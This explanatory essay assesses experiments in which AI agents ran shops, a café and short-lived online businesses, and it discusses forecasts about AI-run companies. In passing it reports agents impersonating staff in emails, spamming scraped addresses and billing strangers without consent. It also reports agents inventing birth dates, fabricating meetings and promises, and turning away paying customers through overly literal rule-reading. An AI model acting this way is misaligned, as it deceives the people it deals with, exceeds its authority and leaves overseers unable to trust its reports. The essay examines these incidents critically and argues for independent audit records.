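In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the staff messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Its instructions were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

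Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which sold online for $15 in total, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but started offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

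Anthropic decided it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a shop, but thought that better instructions and tools could fix many of the faults. For instance, it suspected that Claude was too willing to give discounts because it had been trained as a helpful assistant.

Andon Labs gave the agent more advanced tools for a second phase, and by its own account the shop then did much better. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had expanded to seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company's view that vending machines had become "too easy"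 for the best models.

This is weaker evidence than audited accounts because sales aren't profits, and Petersson was judging his own company's product without a human-run machine to compare it with. Saporiti recalls in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that another of the machines, at the Wall Street Journal, was a failure. Customers may explain some of the difference between offices. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, and few shopkeepers face that all day.

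The first month was good evidence only about Sonnet 3.7 in its original harness. If Petersson is right, a sceptic who took it as evidence about AI in general would have been wrong within a year.

### A shop and a café with human staff

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a later, harder experiment by Andon Labs. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and asked an agent called Luna to turn it into a profitable business. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and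 games.

By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, and SFGate reported in September that it was losing money. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and the lease has years left, so these losses don't show that the shop will fail. Anthropic has released stronger models since Sonnet 4.6. If Andon Labs switched Luna to one of them, the accounts before and after the change would be evidence about two different models.

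The company's café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona manages, has done worse. It started with 300,000 kronor, roughly $30,000, and by June about 94% of that was gone, leaving only about 18,000 kronor to cover further mistakes. Some of the money would have bought equipment and stock that any café needs before it opens, so it wasn't all lost. The café was still unprofitable in November.

Mona made several purchasing mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business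 Boomed* adds that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

But none of these errors cost much. Running Mona was a bigger problem, because it often cost as much as the café's sales for the day. Suppose ingredients take 30% of the price of everything sold, so the café keeps 70%. On a day when Mona costs as much as the café sells, sales would have to be about 43% higher just to pay for the ingredients and the AI, with nothing left for wages or rent.

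The AI bill could shrink without Mona becoming a better manager. Andon Labs might use a cheaper model for routine orders, or the price of the same model might fall. If Mona cost a tenth as much, the bill would equal a tenth of sales, and the café's results would depend much more on Mona's decisions. The café's losses therefore partly reflect the price of AI in 2026, which is a poor guide to its price a few years later.

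Another of Mona's mistakes had little to do with money. PYMNTS reports that it emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees, who hadn't written the emails. The officials it emailed were real people, unlike those in a simulation.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

A single shop can fail because of its location, so it helps to start many businesses at once. Andon Labs did this in MMM-Bench, which it published on December 5, 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could also create other agents to help them.

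The businesses launched on November 30 and ran for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The agents also had to sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

All 15 lost money. In the table, the loss figures come from Andon Labs, the revenue figures come from Faisal, and spending is the sum of the two.

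| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra ranked first on average profit because it lost the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned paying customers away because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, and that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data (新智元, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利*, 2026).

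Astra's conclusion was correct for this contest. A business that never spent a dollar would have lost nothing and beaten all 15, just as a simple rule beat every model in CEO-Bench. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model is best at business. An investor who wanted a working company would probably prefer Fable, which at least found customers.

Fable's results are more encouraging than its second place suggests. It earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent, compared with nine cents for Neon. Its best business, Rescheck Desk, sold energy-code reports that builders need for permits. Rescheck Desk spent about $450 and took in $316, or 70 cents for each dollar. Sales after the 77 hours didn't count, and builders may need another report for their next building.

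Faisal gives one comparison with people. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its ads into purchases, while the typical rate for human-run websites is about 4%. With only 11 sales, Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 3%, but that whole range is below 4%, so the gap is unlikely to be luck alone. Eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks, which would have brought about 26 sales at 4%. If the average sale had been worth the same, Fable would have earned about $1,640 and come within $70 of covering its costs across all five businesses.

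But 4% may be the wrong standard, because an established website has reviews and returning customers, and Fable's websites were less than four days old. A person who opened a website on the same Monday might not have reached 4% either.

The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. In a similar trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as they could. Together they spent $360 on their businesses, while the models cost about $2,800 to run, or $400 each. If the MMM-Bench models had cost that much per business, the average loss would have been about $580 instead of $183. The two trials used different models and harnesses, so the real figure could be much lower or higher.

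Those seven agents made no real sales, though one paid itself $5. Their advertisements appeared 76 times in total, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors, so the trial hardly tested whether they could sell to interested customers. It gave more evidence of what they did without any. Most chose to sleep for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected hundreds of email addresses from a forum for job seekers and sent so much spam that a recipient complained publicly.

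Qwen 3.8 reviewed the code of public software projects and sent the owners unsolicited reports. After email providers blocked it, it billed strangers $12,350 for more reviews, because the payment company would email the invoices. It briefly considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial that began with an existing business. The model took over a live phone app with 61 users and had 24 hours and $350 to make it grow. The app gained five users and no new revenue. Only about $100 of the reported $447 loss came out of the $350 budget, so most of the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

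*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, lists an average final balance of about $15,500 for GPT-6 Astra, or 31 times its starting money. That model's successor sold nothing in the real trial. The simulation covers a year, much longer than the trial's 77 hours, and it also provides customers who already want snacks.

### What 15 failures can show

No profit in 15 attempts sounds conclusive, but the arithmetic is more forgiving. Suppose that each business had the same chance p of making a profit, and that one business's result didn't affect another's. The chance that all 15 fail is then

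(1 − p)^15

which drops to 5% when p is about 18%. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of anything up to about 18%. For a single model, with only five businesses, the upper limit is about 45%.

The businesses weren't independent either. Each group of five ran on the same model, and a model that is too timid to advertise one business is likely to be too timid to advertise the others. All 15 used the same platform in the same few days before Christmas. Survey researchers have a standard correction for groups of this kind:

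effective number of trials = 15 ÷ (1 + 4r)

Here r measures how strongly the results of one model's five businesses are correlated. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all five businesses always succeed or fail together.

| r | Effective number of trials | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 45% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

The results can't show which row is right, because r can't be estimated when nothing succeeds. The correction also doesn't account for anything all 15 businesses had in common, such as the Christmas market.

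Even a precise success rate would be hard to interpret, because it would be the chance of making a profit within 77 hours of launch, and many good companies take months to do that. If only 5% of competent people would make a profit under the same rules, 15 of them would all fail 46% of the time, so 15 failures would be weak evidence against the models. The same failures would be very strong evidence if half of competent people would make a profit.

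So the trial needs a human group with the same money, tools, rules and number of days. Fifteen people might be enough. If five or more of them made a profit and none of the AI businesses did, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, setting aside the problem of independence. Four would fall just short of that threshold. If hardly anyone made a profit, the organisers could compare losses, but they would have to require some minimum spending, or the competitor that did the least would win again.

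It isn't clear whether the people in the trial should be allowed to use AI. Banning it would test whether an AI can replace a founder who works without AI, as was normal in 2020. Allowing it would test whether the AI does better alone than with a person in charge, which is closer to the choice an owner has today. The trial could include one group of each kind.

The simulated vending machine test also lacks human results. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, but that figure doesn't come from a person attempting the test.

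MMM-Bench shows that three of the best models on sale could not make a quick profit in 15 attempts, on one platform and under strict rules. It can't show what models will do in 2028. But it is cheap to repeat, since the 15 businesses lost only $2,742 in total before the cost of the models. If Andon Labs repeated it under the same rules with each new generation of models, the results would measure something closer to running a company than any time horizon does.

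### A dismissal with several authors

Even a profit would support the claim about AI-run companies only if the AI had really been in charge. A dismissal at Andon Market shows how hard it can be to tell from a news story whether an AI was in charge.

In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The headline of Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presents this as the model's decision. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) also attributes the firing to the AI, and the full title adds that it led to financial losses. Stan's account gives no reason to think the firing caused losses, and the shop had never made a profit.

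Stan gives a more complicated account, in which Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier. Luna warned the worker and arranged extra training, but lost track of the policy and took no formal action. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), the staff handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

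Even the recommendation wasn't entirely Luna's own, because a manager can guess what the board thinks when it asks whether a particular employee is still a good fit. Without that question, the worker would apparently have kept arriving late. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

This is evidence that Luna couldn't yet manage staff without help, though it may reassure people who fear ruthless AI bosses, since Luna was more patient than most managers. The cause looks like a fault in the harness, similar to the lost notes in YC-Bench, and it may be easy to fix. Andon Labs could have the software show Luna the handbook every Monday. If Luna still took no action in the next such case, poor memory would no longer explain it.

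### The work that people kept

People did important work in all of these trials, though some of it matters more than the rest.

| Trial | What the AI decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Stock, prices, discounts | Restocked the shop and secretly acted as its wholesaler |
| Andon Market | Brand, stock, prices, hours, hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff, served customers, reviewed the dismissal |
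| Andon Café | Supplies and orders | Prepared the food and drink, and pointed out impossible orders |
| MMM-Bench | Products, websites, advertising | Wrote the rules and provided the accounts |
| Bottleneck Labs | Products, emails, invoices | Stopped two agents and voided their invoices |

Whether a company is AI-run depends on who makes the decisions, so having human baristas doesn't count against the claim that Mona runs the café. Nor does it matter that Andon Labs legally employs everyone at the San Francisco shop. The company's reason for that arrangement, quoted by blooloop, is that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but it adds "For now" and expects that people won't be able to stay in the loop forever.

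Decisions do count, such as Andon Labs' decision to rent a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. The lease is probably one of the business's largest commitments. Andon Labs also decided when to raise the problem of the late worker. Rescues count too. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices before they could lead to refunds, complaints to the bank or a lawsuit, so the agents never faced the full consequences of what they had done.

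Public descriptions tend to leave out this human help. Fortune summarised the idea of the office vending machine as a business that an AI runs "with no human input", but Andon Labs says in its safety report that its staff may help with ordering and restocking when an agent asks. Help with ordering could mean clicking a button or choosing the supplier, and only choosing the supplier would make the AI less of a manager.

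Counting requests for help isn't a good measure of independence either. As long as websites require a date of birth, an honest AI will need more help than a dishonest one and will look less independent on a simple count. In MMM-Bench, Astra asked for help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. But it twice typed an invented date of birth into a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

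Publicity also brings in customers whom an ordinary shop wouldn't get. The archived home page of Andon Market advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of the New York Times and sells art prints by "your AI store owner". Luna admits in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the opening, that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that this won't be enough to sustain the shop through a three-year lease.

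The shop lost money despite its fame, which is slightly stronger evidence against Luna's management than the same loss would be for an unknown shop. If it had made a profit, its fame would have been an obvious alternative explanation. Later AI-run shops won't have the advantage of fame, because newspapers won't cover them as prominently once they are common.

Publicity also affects how long the shop survives. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company told blooloop that it isn't running the shop "for economic opportunity" and wants to be the first to try such things while monitoring them. For either reason, Andon Labs might keep paying the rent on a shop that a normal owner would close. If Andon Market is still open in 2029, that alone won't show that Luna ran it well.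 Judging that would require financial accounts that show how much money Andon Labs had added.

### A record of decisions

When Andon Market came up on the forum Hacker News, someone asked for logs separating the AI's decisions from people's. Luna's post in reply gave only a description, which may be true but can't be checked the way logs could. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post adds that Luna had just approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed the staff schedule.

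An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. During Project Vend, the agent Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to contact Anthropic's security staff, and its notes then described a meeting with security staff that never happened. An agent's own log could contain similar fabrications, so the harness should record each decision automatically as it happens.

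For each decision involving more than some small amount of money, the record should identify who noticed that a decision was needed, who made it, who could have stopped it and who carried it out. It should also include changes to the model, its instructions or its tools, and every message from a person to the agent, since a question can influence the agent as much as an order. In the case of the late worker, it would show that Andon Labs raised the matter, Luna made the recommendation, and Andon Labs approved it and acted on it.

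Outsiders should then look at the value of the decisions as well as their number. Suppose an AI at a hypothetical company approves 990 orders worth $20 each, while the company's owners make ten decisions worth $15,000 each. The AI has made 99% of the decisions but controlled less than 12% of the money. Luna's statement that "most happen without human input" would be true of this company even though people run it.

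Publishing everything would expose employees and customers, so an independent accountant could instead see the full record, compare it with the bank statements and publish only the totals. The owner would have to hand over each day's entries the same day, so that nobody could alter them after a bad month. Bottleneck Labs already does part of this. It has put the full traces of its seven agents online, including their reasoning and every tool use, so outsiders can read the reasoning that led Qwen to send the invoices.

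A record of when people stepped in doesn't show how much difference their help made. The owners could test this by choosing some weeks at random in which they answer no questions and offer no advice, except to prevent illegal or dangerous acts. If the business did equally well in those weeks, the help was probably unimportant. Some effects would take longer than a week to appear, as the late worker shows, so the periods without help might have to last a month or more.

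### Businesses sold as autonomous

Startups now sell platforms for "zero-person" companies, which are meant to have no human staff. Naïve, based in Palo Alto, announced in August 2026 that it had raised $28.5 million to build the infrastructure that agents need to run entire businesses. The funding shows that investors expect demand for such products, but it isn't evidence that the products work. Andon Labs has its own interest in the results, because MMM-Bench ran on Pion, its platform for autonomous companies. It still published a result in which every company lost money. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

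*This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reported in July that Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue within six months, which makes its claim easier to check. The founders had earlier tested AI models on a simulated theme park, where human players did several times better than the leading models.

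By November 9, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and given control of them to a network of agents called Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's was 3% lower than when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. On these figures, one of the three had already met the revenue target.

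The figures come from Skyfall, and its announcement doesn't mention profit. Revenue is easier to raise than profit, because a company can often raise it by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. The announcement doesn't give the starting revenue, and a very small business can double its revenue with a handful of new customers. Skyfall measures the growth "over the last quarter", but Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

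Skyfall says that the second business's revenue had been falling for five years, and that the business has now stabilised and is attracting new customers. If so, Steve may have done more for it than the 3% drop suggests. But without a similar business run by a human for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

Skyfall says in its announcement that the businesses run "autonomously", but also that a human owner makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, software checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally. How much of the business Steve runs therefore depends on the owner's rules, and could vary widely between customers.

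The software labels each decision with the rule it used, which provides much of what a checkable record would need. Skyfall has also promised public dashboards of goals, decisions and changes to the harness. But it plans to hide the names of the businesses, so outsiders won't be able to compare the dashboards with tax filings or ask a customer whether Steve or a person answered the phone.

Skyfall says it will spend another $2 million on five more startups and run them "completely autonomously". If it published the profits of all eight businesses, including any it later sold or closed, readers could see whether the first success was typical. If it reported only the businesses that grew, the failures would go uncounted, as they do with the 100,000 apps.

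## Forecasts, bets and market prices

Many claims about AGI and AI-run companies concern 2030 or later, but even complete accounts from all of Skyfall's businesses would show only what AI can do now. Forecasters therefore look for something they can check sooner, such as a question with an early deadline, a bet, or a market price that should already have moved if investors believed the claim.

### Turning a claim into a question

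The forecast "There will be an AI-run company worth a billion dollars by 2030" has a date, but two people could still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether a particular company counts. The resolution criteria need to specify how to tell whether an AI runs the company, how to measure the company's value, and who decides whether the forecast came true.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for imaginary cases in which a draft question would give the wrong answer. If a draft required an AI to make 90% of a company's decisions, an automated trading fund might already pass, because its software chooses thousands of trades a day while people decide everything else. The draft should therefore require the AI to make most of the decisions in each of four areas, namely products, prices, spending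 and staff. A draft that used share price to measure success could wrongly exclude an AI that runs a division of a large company very well, because the division has no share price.

A company's value is also hard to measure. An investor who pays $10 million for 1% of a private company values the whole company at $1 billion, so one friendly investor could make the claim come true. Sales are a worse measure, since a company can sell a billion dollars' worth of goods at a loss.

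Someone must then apply these rules to records that the company may not want to publish. A usable question might read:

*By the end of 2030, will three accountants, chosen in advance, find that an AI made at least 90% of a company's decisions of each kind, by value, for the previous 12 months, and that independent investors paid at least $100 million for shares at a price that valued the company at $1 billion or more? If the company withholds its records, the answer is no.*

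This is much narrower than the original claim. It would exclude a company that an AI ran very well and funded from its own profits, without ever selling shares.

Some events are very difficult to define. One expert told McCaslin and colleagues that it would matter if someone developed "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category that the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined. The question writers instead asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. That question has a clear answer, but only about Carlsmith's opinion. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would similarly have relied on a panel's judgment of whether AGI existed.

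### Conditional trees

Good criteria don't help anyone who wants an answer before 2030. McCaslin and colleagues looked for earlier events that would change people's forecasts of a distant one. They call the result a conditional tree because it shows how likely the distant event is if each earlier one happens.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a billion-dollar AI-run company by the end of 2030. The table gives invented probabilities for three questions that would have answers by the end of 2027.

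| Question for the end of 2027 | Chance of yes | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an AI-run shop made an audited profit for six months? | 30% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Has an AI scored 90% on the Remote Labor Index? | 60% | 12% | 7% | 1% |
| Has an agent alone built a billion-dollar company? | 0.5% | 100% | 9.5% | 4% |

In each row, the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 10%. For the shop, 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. If the average were 15%, the forecaster would already have reason to believe 15%.

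The last column uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when a forecaster is certain and highest when the forecaster's probability is 50%. A belief of 10% has an entropy of 0.469. A profitable shop would raise the belief to 24%, which is closer to an even chance, so the entropy would rise to 0.795. An unprofitable shop would lower the entropy to 0.242. The average of these two entropies, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.408, which is 13% less than 0.469.

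The question about the shop is the most useful of the three because either answer is reasonably likely, and each would leave the forecaster with very different beliefs. A billion-dollar company would settle the question of whether AI can run a company, but the forecaster hardly expects one by 2027. The Remote Labor Index question is the least useful because this forecaster doubts that the score is strong evidence about running a company. Someone who trusts benchmark trends would find it more useful.

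McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, and asked them to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their beliefs.

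The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative than the popular ones. Answering the best of the 13 would still remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. The outcome of Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor's bet about the Turing test, one of the popular questions, would remove 0.27%. People may follow a question because it is interesting, even if its answer would hardly change their minds about anything else.

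These scores measure how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. Only eight superforecasters took part, and they made some of the estimates in a minute or less. The first answers aren't due until 2030.

People on opposite sides may also want different questions. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI mostly chose questions about whether researchers could align it with human intentions, while sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harm. The debate over AI-run companies probably has the same problem. A believer may change their mind if time horizons stop growing, while a sceptic may wait to see an AI-run shop's accounts. McCaslin and colleagues' second measure estimates how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. A good question for the two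 sides to agree on would score well on both measures.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms of their bet on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They say that four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults, two require an expert and four would stretch the most capable people. The order of their list suggests this grouping:

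| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert |
| Best in the field | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

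If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks he has at least a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or 91%. Marcus would have found it attractive even if he thought Brundage had a 90% chance, so the terms are evidence of Brundage's confidence but almost no evidence of Marcus's. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point gave Brundage only a 17% chance.

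The bet defines its terms more carefully than most public arguments about AGI do. Both men have to agree on the judges, who can take months to decide. The AI doesn't have to be a single system, but ten unrelated systems wouldn't count. The judges will consider what was feasible at a modest cost, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has tried it. After a mathematician questioned the task about proofs, the two men added that an AI should convert 20 papers out of 20.

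The bet has nearly 13 months to go. Astra's success at unfamiliar games is relevant to the task about video games, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much smaller than commercial ones. Astra also formalised the Navier-Stokes proof, which is encouraging for the task about proofs but is only one paper. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges may have to decide whether solving a famous mathematical problem is a "Nobel-caliber" discovery. In September, the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of this list "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI".

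Forrester's complaint that some tasks describe superintelligence matters more given how many of them there are. An AI that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete six tasks, but Brundage would still lose because he also needs two of the four hardest.

The bet would therefore provide much stronger evidence about AGI if Marcus lost than if he won. An AI that managed eight tasks would almost certainly be very general, as both men agree. If AI manages only six or seven, Marcus wins, but that AI might still be as capable as most professionals. To learn about AGI from the bet, a reader would need to know which tasks AI failed as well as who won.

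### The one-person billion-dollar company

A forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes due at the end of this month. In May 2025, his colleague Mike Krieger asked him when the first billion-dollar company with one employee would appear. He said 2026, and gave it a 70% to 80% chance, according to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, an AI-generated account of a later talk. InfoQ (2026) also reports that he repeated the forecast this May. He said then that there were already billion-dollar companies with two people and one-person companies worth hundreds of millions, but he didn't name any.

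Altman had made a similar forecast without a date. He told an interviewer that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year there would be "a one-person billion-dollar company" (Fortune, 2024).

People most often cite Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, as the company that fulfilled these forecasts. Matthew Gallagher started it from his home in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, and his only hire is his brother. PYMNTS's *The Weekender* gives first-year sales of $401 million and a profit margin of 16.2%, which works out to about $65 million. According to PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, sales are heading for $1.8 billion this year. Moneywise reports that Altman told the New York Times he had won his bet.

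On the wording, he hadn't, because Medvi has two people and the $1.8 billion is a projection of its sales, not a valuation. A business with such profits could well be worth more than $1 billion, but its legal troubles would worry a buyer. Drug Discovery and Development reports that the US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter in February for misbranding its drugs. Medvi says it never received one and that the letter was for a marketing affiliate, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. Moneywise reports that the company also faces a class action lawsuit and allegations that it used deepfake images in its advertising.

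Employee counts are also a poor measure of what AI does. Outside firms provide Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Its rival Hims and Hers has 2,442 employees to Medvi's two, but the difference mostly reflects how much work Medvi buys from other companies. A founder could have cut a payroll to one by outsourcing before language models existed, though AI may have replaced the people who would have built the website and advertisements. In *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, Forrester also looked more closely and was unconvinced.

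If no qualifying company appears by December 31, Amodei's forecast will have failed. That wouldn't prove he was overconfident, because events with a 75% chance fail to happen a quarter of the time. Forecasters often grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A miss at 75% scores 0.56, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. It takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster has poor judgement or was just unlucky, and executives rarely attach probabilities to theirs.

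Even a success would have supported only a modest claim. Gallagher runs Medvi, so it is no more AI-run than any other business whose owner uses a lot of software.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The April 2025 scenario AI 2027 is easier to grade because it contains many predictions with numbers. It describes AI automating programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

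| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | October |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged its results by category. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the group considers less important. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

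Although the group graded its own forecasts, it chose the average that made it look worse. It also published its figures, so anyone can redo the calculation.

The group then stretched the rest of the scenario to fit the slower pace. The events of 2027 were due between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing and staff to slow, so it pushed the range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that one pace applies to the whole scenario, including stages that haven't begun.

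Results since February have been mixed for the group's forecast. In a central version of it, AI completes three-week programming tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Astra's 50% horizon is about one work week, and its 80% horizon would be about five hours if it is still around an eighth of that. Closing the gap would take between four and five doublings, or about 16 months at the recent rate. But in the same scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of this year. METR's October assessment of Anthropic, combined with Cotra's simple model, implies a figure of about 3 (range 1.6 to 5). If that is right, the 1.9 prediction may be too low, though it looked too high in February.

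Revenue has also run further ahead of AI 2027, according to a comment on Second Thoughts by someone involved in the grading. Yet *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*, which grades another well-known set of predictions, puts AI revenue well behind the $100 billion a year those predictions gave. Being ahead of a forecast therefore means little unless we know how bold the forecast was.

### What the expert dates mean

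Experts who study AI give much later dates than either of those scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The question was stricter than those dates suggest. It first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that this happens. AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the same summary words the definition differently, as beating the top human performance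 on the vast majority of such tasks.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100. Assuming it did, the experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% nearer 2057 than 2050, although combining medians this way is only approximate.

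The word "every" also excludes an AI that beats nearly all professionals at everything except, for example, counselling. Such an AI might still run a shop well, so the survey doesn't give a date for AI-run companies.

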